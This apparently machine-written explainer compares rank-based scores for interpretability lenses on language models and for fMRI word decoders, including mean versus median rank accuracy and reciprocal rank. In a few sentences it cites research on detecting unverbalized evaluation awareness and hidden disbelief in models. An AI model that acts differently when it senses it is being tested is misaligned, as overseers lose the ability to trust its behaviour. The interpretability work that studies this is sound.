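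It helps to work out what this score does to a single rank. If a target's best rank across the layers is *r*, it counts as a miss for every *k* below *r* and as a hit from *r* onwards. When *k* runs from 1 to some maximum *K*, the target's contribution is approximately

1 − log *r* / log *K*

With *K* at 1,000, for example, first place scores 1, tenth place 0.67 and hundredth place 0.33. Dropping from first to second lowers the score as much as dropping from 50th to 100th. By contrast, hundredth place in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens still has a rank accuracy of 0.9996.

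The paper plots the scores in a chart and describes the differences in words:

| Prompts | Unspoken target | J-lens against logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The linking fact in a two-step question | Modestly better | Behind both |
| Association | An idea that a passage evokes but does not name | Modestly better | Recovers almost nothing |
| Multilingual | The English word for an answer in another language | Substantially better | Behind both |
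| Order of operations | An intermediate result in a sum | Substantially better | Behind both |
| Poetry | The rhyme word planned for the next line | Substantially better | Recovers almost nothing |
| Typo | The correct spelling of a misspelled word | Substantially better | Behind both |

A prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun shows how the lenses differ. Through successive layers, the J-lens's top token changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". With the tuned lens, "red" ranks first from layer 38 onwards. Intermediate words such as "Mars" appear lower in its list in some layers, behind predictions of the output.

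The tuned lens does worst on association and poetry, where the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break. The next token at these positions is rarely informative, so a lens that has learned to predict it reveals little. The ranking changed when Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token instead. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. A lens can therefore be good at predicting the output without being good at finding the intermediate steps, or the reverse.

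Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens outperforms the logit lens in early layers almost entirely because of its constant vector. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readouts in those layers. The constant is the same for every state, so it can improve the average prediction without using any information about the particular state being read.

The group that invented the J-lens made the comparison and wrote the prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an outside replication of that paper's core claims on another open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe the logit lens as very useful in practice, and say that in the layers where it works, it captures much of the same content as the J-lens.

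### One score from many layers

A lens ranks the target separately at each layer, so researchers need a rule for combining the ranks. Gurnee and colleagues take the best rank "at any layer". This gives every target many chances to rank highly, but few would do so by luck. For example, Qwen 3.6 27B has a lens for 63 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. If every layer ranked the tokens at random, a target would reach the top ten in at least one layer in at most 63 × 10/248,320 of cases, or about 0.25%.

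The rule's drawback is that a word that reaches the top ten in one layer counts as much as a word that stays there for 20 layers.

Yan and colleagues count persistence directly. They ran the same six tasks on Qwen3-8B and counted the combinations of layer and token position at which the target was in the top ten. The average was 18.7 overall and ranged by task from 4.7 for association to 40.1 for multilingual prompts. When they rebuilt the lens using only the 20% of position pairs through which changes spread most strongly, the overall average rose to 22.1, although the count for multihop questions fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. Longer prompts have more positions and so allow higher counts, which makes the measure useful for comparing lenses on the same prompts but not for comparing tasks.

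Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, averages the target's rank over layers 24 to 59 of Qwen 3.6 27B. His main experiment tests whether a word ranks higher when the task requires it. The model reads a passage, and the target is the name of the passage's language. In one version of the task, the model must look up the language in a small table and answer with the matching symbol. In the control version, it answers a yes-or-no question that doesn't require identifying the language. Accuracy was 94% in both versions over 200 passages, but the target's percentile rank (the same as rank accuracy) was 0.089 higher when the task required the language.

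The lookup table contains the names of languages, and a word can rank higher just because it appears in the prompt. Mazaheri therefore put the same table in every version of the prompt. When he left it out of some versions, the effect grew by 26%.

He also found that the layer where the effect seemed largest depended on the scale. The difference between the two versions was largest at layer 26 on the percentile scale and at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale. The target's rank improved by a factor of about 17 at layer 26 and about 3,000 at layer 41.

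Both scales use the same ranks. In a vocabulary of this size, a move from 60,000th place to 3,500th raises percentile rank by 0.23, while a move from 3,000th to first raises it by only 0.012. The percentile scale therefore gives most weight to changes far down the list. By layers 40 to 44, the target already had a percentile rank above 0.999 in 92% of the readings in which the model needed the language, so it could hardly rise further. The logarithmic scale is better suited to claims about which word ranks first.

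### The R-lens

The R-lens, a variant of the J-lens from August 2026, is meant to give clearer readouts in early layers. Its developers suspected that the J-lens fails there because errors accumulate when the Jacobian is computed backwards through many layers. They changed that computation but kept the formula for reading a state. The new computation uses rules from a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. One rule, for example, treats the number that each normalization step divides by as a constant.

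They tested the R-lens on five kinds of prompt similar to those of Gurnee and colleagues, leaving out the order-of-operations prompts. They checked at each layer whether the target was in the top ten and averaged the results over layers. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest model of each of the two architectures but scored higher on all the others. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

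The gain comes partly from averaging over layers, which favors a lens that shows the concept earlier. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. Averaging favors the R-lens here, whereas the "at any layer" rule would count both lenses as successful. The developers recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation from layer to layer, because the J-lens usually finds the same concepts in later layers. One exception is the word "Verona", where "Italy" ranked first around layer 5 with the R-lens but below 1,000th with the J-lens.

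The developers conclude that early layers do contain concepts of this kind and that the J-lens misses them. Their evidence is an experiment on 30 multihop questions in which they removed the target's direction from the state. On nearly all models, accuracy fell further with R-lens directions than with J-lens directions. This shows that the directions affect the answer, but not that the model has already worked out "Japan" at layer 2. A state that represents only "sushi" may usually lead later layers to "Japan". A matrix that summarizes those layers would then rank "Japan" high, and removing the direction would still reduce accuracy.

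### Comparing a state with a concept vector

Researchers can also look for a concept by recording the model's state while it processes that concept, then checking whether another state points in a similar direction. This method does not use the vocabulary.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, built concept vectors for 50 words. For "aquariums", he prompted the model with "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average state for 100 other words, which removes what these requests have in common.

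In one experiment, he asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word. At each token, he measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and the word's vector, and did the same with the vectors of other unrelated words for comparison. In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the similarity to "aquariums" was high when the model was told to think about aquariums. It was lower, but still higher than for the comparison words, when the model was told not to think about them. The basic pattern held in every model he tested, and promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

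The result also depended on the layer tested. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the similarity had fallen to the level of the comparison words by the final layer, so a test at that layer would have shown no difference.

Lindsey reported similarities rather than ranks, but sorting all 50 vectors by similarity would turn his experiment into a ranking test. Ranks would hide how much the similarities differ. If the similarity to "aquariums" were 0.20 under the first instruction and 0.05 under the second, and no other word exceeded 0.02, "aquariums" would rank first both times, even though the first similarity is four times the second. But a similarity of 0.05 is hard to interpret without the other words' scores, and a rank already takes those into account.

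Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the J-lens. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" was the top token across a range of layers. Over many trials, they counted a success whenever the target ranked first at any layer and position. The success rate was approximately zero without an instruction, substantial when the model was told to think about the concept, and lower but above zero when it was told to ignore the concept. Requiring first place in the whole vocabulary is strict enough to separate these conditions, but requiring first place among 50 words might not be.

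The two methods can also disagree about the same state, because they rely on different parts of it. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors using Lindsey's procedure and reconstructed each one from 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of its variance. Cosine similarity to the whole concept vector therefore depends mostly on the part that the reconstruction leaves out.

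### Tokens, word lists, vectors and phrases

The candidates in a ranking test can take several forms, and each leaves something out.

A lens usually ranks single tokens, but many concepts have no token of their own. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension of the J-lens for words and phrases that span several tokens. Even when a token ranks first, its meaning may be unclear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which could be the start of "photoperiodism" or another word. Several tokens can also express the same concept. In the Gemma example, the J-lens ranked "Spiders" first, so a researcher who had specified the singular "spider" would need a rule for whether the plural counts.

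A word list can capture a theme as well as such variants. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) investigated whether a model treats a statement as false while answering as if it were true. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "mistaken", along with Chinese equivalents, appeared in the J-lens readout. In the original model, these words were far more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. After the researchers trained the model to accept facts in its prompt, the words were no more prominent for false facts than for true ones.

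A list doesn't show which word was responsible or what it referred to. The word "wrong" might refer to the supplied fact, the user's question or the model's own draft answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes scoring lists by the logarithm of their words' total probability, averaged over layers 24 to 58. One word with a probability of 5% then counts for more than 20 words with 0.1% each, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the whole theme is present.

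A concept vector can represent things that no word in the vocabulary expresses well. Lindsey made one for text in capital letters by subtracting the model's state for an ordinary prompt from its state for the same kind of prompt in capitals. But a vector includes every difference between the prompts that produced it, and he acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one. A test with vectors also covers only concepts that someone has built a vector for, whereas a lens can reveal a word that nobody was looking for.

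The fourth form is a phrase or a whole description. Sutradhar and Roger mention two methods, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, that decode a state into free text. Free text can express ideas such as "the user is probably testing me", which neither a token nor a short list expresses. But it isn't chosen from a set of candidates, so there is no rank or chance level. To get a rank and a chance level, researchers would have to compare the text with a fixed list of descriptions, as they can with captions decoded from brain scans.

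### How the test differs from brain decoding

A model's state contains no scanner noise, so recording the same state repeatedly, as fMRI researchers do, doesn't help. The uncertainty is whether a result would hold for other prompts, so researchers need many different ones. Mazaheri, for example, calculated his margins of error by resampling his 200 passages.

Researchers also have access to the entire state. The 2009 fMRI study discarded most voxels as too noisy, while a lens uses every number in the residual stream. Choosing which layer and token position to read is difficult, because someone who searches all of them for a good rank is likely to find one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* limits this freedom by taking its range of layers from the earlier work of Gurnee and colleagues, without using its own labels to choose them.

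A lens also differs from the 2009 study in its semantic space. It takes the candidates and their vectors from the model, whereas the study used a chosen outside space that could itself cause a poor result. The lens's ranking is therefore specific to that model and reflects arbitrary details of how the model divides text into tokens.

"Held-out" also loses its original meaning. Fitting a J-lens uses no concept labels, so no word is more held-out than any other. "Spider" may well occur in the text used for fitting, and the model learned the entry for "spider" in its unembedding matrix during its own training. A good rank for "spider" is therefore not evidence of a decoder generalizing to a new concept, the main achievement of the 2009 study. That study's bias towards training nouns has no exact counterpart here, although a lens can favour certain tokens for other reasons. In *J Lens*, an unsuccessful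 replication on the older model GPT-2, only generic filler such as commas and spaces reached the top five.

A concept vector is computed from the model's response to the target word itself, so the target is not held out and only the context is new in the test. Trained probes are usually tested in the same way. Mazaheri trained a probe to identify the language of a passage, then tested it on new passages in the same languages. The probe was right 57.5% of the time even when the task did not require the language, compared with about 9% when he shuffled the labels. A trained probe can thus recover information when the matching word ranks relatively low in a lens.

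Finally, brain researchers usually know the target because they put it on the screen. In the lens tests, researchers exclude words that appear in the prompt and infer the target from the logic of the task, and this inference can be wrong. A model may have seen enough text about webs and eight legs to answer the spider question without the intermediate step. A poor rank for "spider" would then be accurate, but the test would count it as a failure of the lens. The R-lens developers used only multihop and multilingual questions that the model answered correctly. This removes cases in which the reasoning failed, but not those in which the model reached the right answer by another route.

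## Why mean and median rank scores diverge

A ranking test produces one rank for every state a researcher decodes, and most papers reduce those ranks to a single average. Palatucci and colleagues reported both the mean and the median rank accuracy for their fMRI decoder, and with a list of 941 nouns, the median was typically about ten percentage points higher. The mean depends on how far down the list each target fell, while the median is the score of the middle trial and would stay the same if every trial below it got worse.

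### The mean as a series of two-way choices

Suppose a decoder ranks five candidates in each of three trials, and the target comes first, second and fifth. The target beats all four distractors in the first trial, three in the second and none in the third, so its rank accuracies are 1, 0.75 and 0. Their mean is 0.58, which equals the share of all comparisons that the target wins (7 of 12), while their median is 0.75.

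A target's rank accuracy is the share of distractors it beats, with a tie counting as half a win if tied candidates share their average rank. For any set of ranks, the mean over trials is therefore the share of all comparisons that the targets win. This makes mean rank accuracy equal to average pairwise accuracy for a fixed decoder and candidate set. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023), a survey of more than 30 studies, makes the same connection, noting that a word with a percentile rank of 80% beats a random member of the list 80% of the time.

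Statisticians call a state's rank accuracy the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, a researcher accepts every candidate that scores above a threshold, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots the share of correct candidates accepted against the share of distractors accepted. The area under the curve is the probability that a correct candidate outscores a distractor. A ranking test has one correct candidate per state, so this probability is the share of distractors that the correct candidate outscores.

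Mean rank accuracy can differ from the area under the ROC curve if the researcher pools the scores from all states and draws a single curve. Suppose the target scores 0.3 and its only distractor 0.2 in one state, and the target scores 0.9 and its only distractor 0.8 in another. Each target scores higher than its own distractor, so the mean rank accuracy is 1. Pooling also compares the first target with the second distractor, which scores higher, so the area falls to 0.75.

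Many brain-decoding papers instead report joint pairwise accuracy, which matches two brain images to two words at once, so a clear image can make up for a poor one. *Cross-view Brain Decoding* (2022) counts a pair as correct if the two predictions' total similarity to their own words is higher than the total with the words swapped. If the margins for the two images are independent and follow the same normal distribution, a decoder that gets 70% of single comparisons right will get 77% of joint ones right. The 77% joint accuracy that the 2008 noun study reported would then correspond to about 70% for images judged one at a time.

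*From brain space to distributional space* (Minnema and Herbelot, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a decoder predicts only "dog" badly. The decoder's joint pairwise accuracy can still be 100%, because the other word in each pair containing "dog" is predicted well enough to compensate. Rank accuracy scores each word separately, so the poor rank of "dog" would lower the mean.

In practice the two scores stay close, so reporting both adds little information. When Minnema and Herbelot rebuilt the ridge regression decoder of Pereira and colleagues and ran it on the same 180 words, joint pairwise accuracy averaged 0.76 per participant and rank accuracy averaged 0.73. The decoder did much worse on their other measures. The average cosine similarity between predicted and correct vectors was 0.09. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours of each predicted vector and those of the correct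 vector was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.03 for random predictions. A prediction can be far from its target and still get a good rank if most other candidates are even farther from the prediction.

### The gap in the 941-noun test

When the decoder used the human-rated features, the median rank accuracy was above 90% for every participant. A rank accuracy of 90% means that 94 words rank ahead of the target, compared with 188 at 80%. The decoder would seem about twice as precise if judged by its median rather than its mean.

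Together, the mean and median put bounds on the average score of the poorer half of the nouns. If a participant has a median of exactly 0.9 and a mean of exactly 0.8, the better half of the nouns score between 0.9 and 1, so their average lies in that range. The poorer half must then average between 0.6 and 0.7 to bring the overall mean to 0.8. At those scores, an average of 282 to 376 words rank ahead of the target, compared with 470 for guessing.

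A decoder's median rank score puts almost no constraint on the lower half of its scores. If just over half of the scores are 0.9 and the rest are zero, the median is 0.9 but the mean is about 0.45, which is below chance. If just over half are 1 and the rest are 0.9, the median is 1 and the mean is about 0.95.

Palatucci and colleagues attribute the gap to words that the decoder consistently predicted badly. It typically did well on animals, body parts, foods, tools and vehicles, and often did badly on furniture, insects and man-made items. Three weak categories are enough to produce a gap of this size. The 60 nouns came from 12 categories of five, so if the 15 nouns in three categories scored 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and the other 45 scored 0.9, the median would be 0.9 and the mean 0.8.

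A better decoder for furniture and insects might not change the median. Raising the 15 weak nouns from 0.5 to 0.8 would lift the mean to 0.875 but leave the median at 0.9. The median would also stay the same if the decoder lost all its information about those 15 nouns.

The same nouns ranked poorly across participants. If lapses of attention or noisy scans had caused the poor ranks, the nouns would have differed from one participant to another. The gap between mean and median could have been just as large, since neither depends on which noun a rank belongs to. But the pattern matters for improving the decoder, because random failures call for better data, while repeated failures on furniture may call for a better description of furniture or more furniture in the training set.

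Any good decoder is likely to have a mean rank accuracy below its median, because rank accuracy cannot exceed 1. If the median is 0.9, a noun can score at most 0.1 above it but up to 0.9 below it. A few very low scores therefore lower the mean by more than perfect scores can raise it.

### Hits mixed with guesses

The simplest model of an uneven decoder has two outcomes. In a share *p* of trials, the target ranks first and its rank accuracy is 1. In the others the decoder guesses, so the rank accuracy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and averages 0.5. The overall mean is

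*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = (1 + *p*)/2

The median is the score *m* that half of all trials fall below. Only guesses score below 1, and a fraction *m* of the guesses score below *m*. Setting (1 − *p*)*m* equal to 0.5 gives

*m* = 0.5/(1 − *p*)

This formula applies while *p* is below one half. Once the decoder gets half the trials right, the middle trial is a hit and the median is 1.

| Share of exact hits | Mean rank accuracy | Median rank accuracy |
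|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 1.00 |

When *p* is below one half, the median exceeds the mean by *p*²/(2(1 − *p*)), which is tiny for a weak decoder and grows quickly as *p* approaches one half. Above one half, the median stays at 1 while the mean rises toward 1. The median is therefore higher than the mean at every level of success between complete guessing and perfection, and it can suggest a flawless decoder even when half the answers are guesses.

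This model does not fit the 941-noun test. It would need exact hits in 44% of trials to produce a median of 0.9, but the correct noun ranked first in only 26 of 540 trials (4.8%). If the ranks in the other trials had been random, the mean and median would both have been about 0.52, so most of the good scores must have come from near misses.

We can add near misses to the model. Suppose the decoder places 71% of nouns at random within the top 15% of the list, or roughly the first 141 places, and ranks the other 29% at random across the whole list. Its median is then 0.9 and its mean is 0.8, close to the real figures. But it would produce only about three exact hits in 540 trials, while the real decoder produced 26, so the real decoder's successes must have clustered closer to first place than this model assumes.

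### Different decoders with the same mean

A decoder that ranks the target first in half of all trials and guesses on the rest has an expected mean rank accuracy of 0.75. A decoder that almost never ranks the target first can have the same mean.

Karamolegkou and colleagues give an example in which brain activity shows only whether a word is long or short, and half the words fall into each group. A decoder that identifies the right group will put all the words in that group first, in random order. The target then ranks above every distractor in the other group and, on average, half of those in its own, so the mean rank accuracy is 0.75. With 941 candidates, the target comes first in about 0.2% of trials, twice the rate expected by chance.

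They use this example to argue that the scores of 0.7 to 0.8 common in brain decoding may reflect very shallow features of the words. The example proves that such scores are possible without any information about meaning, but establishing that word length explains a particular result would require a test with candidates of equal length.

The median does separate these two decoders, at 0.75 for the one that recognises only word length and 1 for the one that alternates between hits and guesses. In other cases the median is more misleading than the mean. Suppose a decoder ranks 40% of items first and gives the other 60% a rank accuracy of 0.45, just below the middle of the list. The mean is 0.67, but the median is 0.45, which would suggest that the decoder is worse than guessing even though it identifies 40% of items perfectly.

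The median is lower here because the failures all sit at about the same place in the list. In the hit-or-chance model, failures spread evenly over the list, so some score well by luck. Those lift the median above the mean when the decoder has fewer than 50% hits. A decoder could produce the lower median if it has learned a few categories very well and makes nearly the same generic prediction for everything else.

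### Scores that emphasise the top of the list

Neither the mean nor the median rank shows how often the target comes first or close to it. Knowledge graph researchers have studied this problem in detail. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Researchers test a model by having it rank all entities as possible ends of a missing link. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) compares the statistics that summarise such ranks.

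Top-*k* accuracy, which Hoyt and colleagues call hits at *k*, is suitable when someone will see only the first *k* results, such as a page of search results. It measures only whether a result ranks in the first *k*, so when *k* is ten, first place scores the same as tenth, and 11th the same as 900th. Hoyt and colleagues consider it less suitable for comparing models for this reason.

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/*r* over all trials, where *r* is the rank in each trial. First place scores 1, second place 0.5, tenth place 0.1 and hundredth place 0.01. There is no cut-off, but only the first few places contribute much. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5 to a trial's score, while moving from 900th to tenth adds less than 0.1.

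The geometric mean rank lies between these extremes. It is the average of the ranks' logarithms, converted back into a rank. Halving a rank has the same effect anywhere in the list, as with the logarithmic score for lenses. Hoyt and colleagues show that the ordinary mean rank, the geometric mean rank and the inverse of the mean reciprocal rank belong to one family of averages. Of the three, the first is the most sensitive to the worst ranks and the last is the most sensitive to the best, so Hoyt and colleagues propose the geometric mean as the best compromise.

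Palatucci and colleagues printed the top of the list for eight nouns, so we can compare the statistics on real ranks. The results are much better than average because they presumably chose these nouns as illustrations, and all eight come from the participant with the highest score on two-way choices.

| Target | Rank among 941 | Words ahead of it | Rank accuracy | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
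| bear, foot, screwdriver, train | 1 | none | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| truck | 2 | jeep | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| celery | 5 | beet, artichoke, grape, cabbage | 0.996 | 0.20 |
| house | 6 | supermarket, hotel, theater, school, factory | 0.995 | 0.17 |
| pants | 21 | clothing, vest, t-shirt, clothes and 16 others | 0.979 | 0.05 |

The eight nouns have a mean rank accuracy of 0.996 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.61. Half are exact hits, and three-quarters are in the top five. Their ordinary mean rank is 4.75, and their geometric mean rank is 2.4.

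If "pants" had ranked 201st instead of 21st, the ordinary mean rank would rise from 4.75 to 27, although the rank of only one noun in eight had changed. The geometric mean rank would rise from 2.4 to 3.2, and the mean reciprocal rank would still round to 0.61. If instead "truck" had overtaken "jeep", the mean reciprocal rank would rise to 0.68, while the mean rank accuracy would rise by only 0.0001.

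Ranking the correct word, "truck", second behind "jeep" is a failure for a device that has to name the word a person is thinking of. But if the test is meant to show whether brain activity carries information about meaning, a list that starts with jeep, truck, minivan, bus and sedan is strong evidence that it does, even though it counts as a miss under top-1 accuracy.

The following table applies the statistics to the invented decoders described above, all with 941 candidates.

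| Decoder | Mean rank accuracy | Median rank accuracy | First place | Top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Geometric mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% hits, 50% guesses | 0.75 | 1.00 | 50% | 51% | 0.50 | 19 |
| Always in the top half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.01 | 175 |
| 40% hits, 60% just below the middle | 0.67 | 0.45 | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 43 |
| 71% in the top 15%, 29% guesses | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.03 | 92 |
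| Guessing only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 348 |

The decoder that places 71% of targets in the top 15% of the list has the highest mean rank accuracy. The decoder with 50% hits is the best by every other statistic. The decoder with 40% hits has the lowest mean and median apart from guessing, but it identifies the right word about 75 times as often as the decoder with the highest mean. A researcher who picks the statistic after seeing the ranks could make either of these last two decoders look better.

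Karamolegkou and colleagues recommend prioritizing top-1 accuracy, along with two measures of whether the decoder preserves the relationships between words. Guessing among *n* candidates gives an expected top-1 accuracy of only 1/*n*, and shallow features such as word length cannot produce a high score unless the list is very short. However, a noisy recording may yield very few hits. In the 941-noun test, 514 of the 540 trials add nothing to the top-1 score, though many were near misses.

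The same survey suggests that top-*k* accuracy must be nearly perfect once pairwise accuracy exceeds (*n* − *k*)/*n*. This holds when the ranks lie close together, but not in general. With 100 candidates and *k* = 10, the threshold is 0.9. A decoder that ranks half its targets first and half 18th has a mean rank accuracy of 0.91, but a top-ten accuracy of only 50%.

Top-*k* accuracy also depends on the number of candidates. In *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), accuracy on the 50 most frequent words falls steadily as the number of candidates grows from 50 to 1,600. The next section covers ways to adjust for this.

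### Percentile ranks in a large vocabulary

Rank accuracy has the same chance level for any number of candidates, but this makes it barely distinguish between ranks near the top when the candidate set is a language model's whole vocabulary. Mazaheri points out that on a model with 248,320 tokens, first place and 25th place differ by only 0.0001 in percentile rank. Someone reading the top 20 tokens would see a target ranked first and miss one ranked 25th, but both scores are the same to three decimal places.

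The mean of percentile rank scores mostly reflects the failures. Suppose 92 of 100 readings rank the target word 25th and the other eight rank it 60,000th. Improving all 92 from 25th to first would raise the mean by less than 0.0001. Moving the other eight from 60,000th to 50,000th would raise it by 0.003, about 36 times as much, even though the word would still be too far down the list for anyone to see. The median has the opposite weakness, since it would be 0.9999 or higher in every case despite the eight failures.

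Mazaheri reports both the logarithm of the rank and a margin, which compares the target's log-probability with that of other words of similar frequency. Several of his conclusions depended on whether he used these measures or percentile rank.

One experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B measured how far copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another moved the lens readout towards the language of the first prompt's passage. On the logarithmic scale, copying the state at layer 39 had 25 to 38 times the largest effect found in the earlier layers, depending on how the prompts were paired. On the percentile scale, the ratio was only 1.1 to 2.7, and the margins of error included no difference. The percentile scale compressed the effect where it was strongest, so a researcher using that scale alone would have had no reason to single out layer 39.

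The models also rank differently on the two scales. Mazaheri compared prompts in which the model had to work out the passage's language with prompts that told it which language to use. Of the four models tested, gemma-4-31B showed the largest effect on the percentile scale (0.086, against 0.035 to 0.050 in the others) but the smallest on the logarithmic scale (0.17, against 1.31 to 1.54). The effect was positive in all four models on both scales.

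Such a reversal can occur when the target's rank changes mostly far down the list in one model, where the percentile scale is more sensitive, and mostly near the top in another, where the logarithmic scale is more sensitive.

One result had opposite signs on the two measures. When the prompt named a language and asked for the matching symbol, the percentile rank of the passage's true language was 0.039 higher than in the control task, but its margin over comparison words was 1.26 lower. Both can be true if the target rises above many unrelated tokens while the comparison words rise even more. Mazaheri treats this result as a warning rather than a finding about the model.

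### Fair pairwise accuracy with few exact hits

Published brain-decoding results show how far apart the statistics can be. In *Improving Brain Decoding Methods and Evaluation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues used brain scans for 180 words that Pereira and colleagues had collected. In the harder of two settings, they trained the decoder on other participants' scans and tested it on a new person. In the easier setting, they also fine-tuned it on some of that person's scans. The pairwise accuracies on their slides range from 68.7% to 74.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

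Pascual and colleagues then had the decoder choose among all 180 words. Without training on scans from the person being tested, it ranked the correct word first 2.6% of the time and in the top five 9.8% of the time. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 4.2% and 12.9%. Guessing would give 0.6% and 2.8%, so the decoder had clearly learned something, but its first choice was still wrong more than 95% of the time.

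The two kinds of score do not summarise exactly the same ranks, because the network's last layer produces different outputs for the two tests. It produces a 300-number word vector for the pairwise test, as in the original study, and a probability for each word for the 180-way test. This change could explain some of the difference between the scores.

In earlier work from the same group, *Brain2Word*, Affolter, Egressy and colleagues (2020) used a ridge regression decoder to predict word vectors from these scans, then searched for the nearest of the 180 words. The correct word came first 0.94% of the time and reached the top five 4.5% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Minnema and Herbelot's ridge decoder, tested on the same participants' data, had a mean rank accuracy of 0.73, which puts the correct word about 49th on average. The two decoders did not have equally clean data, because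 Minnema and Herbelot averaged each participant's scans of a word before decoding, while Affolter and colleagues decoded the three ways of presenting it separately. Even so, a reader who saw only the mean of 0.73 would not expect the correct word to come first less than 1% of the time.

Affolter and colleagues' network reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.86 on the participant they used for tuning, and its separately trained output for naming words ranked the correct word first 6.3% of the time. Under the hit-or-chance model, a mean of 0.86 would require about 73% exact hits. The network evidently got most of its pairwise wins by ranking the target high but not first.

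Their results also show that top-1 accuracy can respond more strongly to improvements than pairwise accuracy. Four changes to the network raised pairwise accuracy from 0.83 to 0.86 and top-1 accuracy from 4.1% to 6.3%, an increase of more than half. But with 540 scans from one person, that increase means 34 correct scans instead of 22. Because top-1 accuracy depends on very few trials, it is sensitive both to real improvements at the top of the list and to luck.

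### Reporting the ranks themselves

Hoyt and colleagues note that the full distribution of ranks gives complete insight into performance, while averages are just more convenient. A single graph can show the whole distribution by plotting top-*k* accuracy for every *k*, from one to the length of the list.

That curve shows most of the statistics in this section. Its height at *k* = 1 is the share of exact hits. The median rank is the value of *k* where the curve reaches 50%. The curve's average height over all *k* from 1 to *N* − 1 is the mean rank accuracy, because a target at rank *r* counts as a success for *N* − *r* of those *N* − 1 values. For a long list, a logarithmic axis for *k* is better because it gives ranks 1 to 10 as much room as ranks 10 to 100. On a linear axis with 248,320 tokens, the first hundred ranks would be too narrow to see.

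The curve doesn't show which items ranked well, so researchers should also publish the ranks by item. The 2009 study had 60 nouns and nine participants, and its 540 ranks would fit in a one-page table. A noun that ranks badly for all nine people suggests a problem with the noun, such as a poor description in the semantic space or too few similar nouns in the training data, while one that ranks badly for only two people suggests a problem with their scans. Making the same table with the corpus features would help separate these causes. If furniture ranked well with one set of features and badly with the other, the scans must contain information about furniture that one set fails to capture.

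Each category also needs its own average, because an overall score can hide differences between categories. An overall score of 0.8 or 0.9 is little help in judging whether the 2009 decoder could recognise a chair, since the decoder usually ranked vehicles well but often did not rank furniture well. The mean is more practical than the median here because the overall mean is the average of the category means, weighted by the number of items in each. Readers can therefore see how much each category contributes to the overall mean, whereas medians do not combine in this way.

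## How the candidate set shapes the score

A target's rank depends on the distractors as well as on the decoder. For the same decoded state, the target can rank first in one candidate list and 50th in another, so the researcher's choice of list partly determines the score.

### Longer lists

Suppose 2% of familiar nouns match a decoder's prediction better than the target does. A researcher ranks the target among distractors drawn at random from the familiar nouns.

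| Distractors | Expected rank | Expected rank accuracy | Probability of first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.98 | 36% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.98 | about 2 in a billion |

The decoder and the state are the same in every row. Adding distractors of the same kind makes the raw rank worse and first place much less likely, but does not change expected rank accuracy.

This holds only if the new distractors resemble the old ones. In the 2009 fMRI study they probably did not, because only the short list was full of training nouns.

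### Adjusting for length

A raw mean rank conveys little without the number of candidates. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) point out that a mean rank of 10 may be excellent among a million candidates but is about what guessing would produce among 20. They propose the adjusted mean rank, which is the mean rank divided by the mean rank expected from guessing, (*N* + 1)/2 for *N* candidates. In their example, it is 10/10.5, or 0.95, with 20 candidates and 0.00002 with a million. Guessing gives 1, and lower values are better.

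They also define an index that runs in the more familiar direction:

adjusted mean rank index = 1 − (mean rank − 1)/(expected mean rank − 1)

The index is 1 if the target always comes first, 0 for guessing and −1 if the target always comes last. In the example, it is 0.05 for the short list and 0.99998 for the long one.

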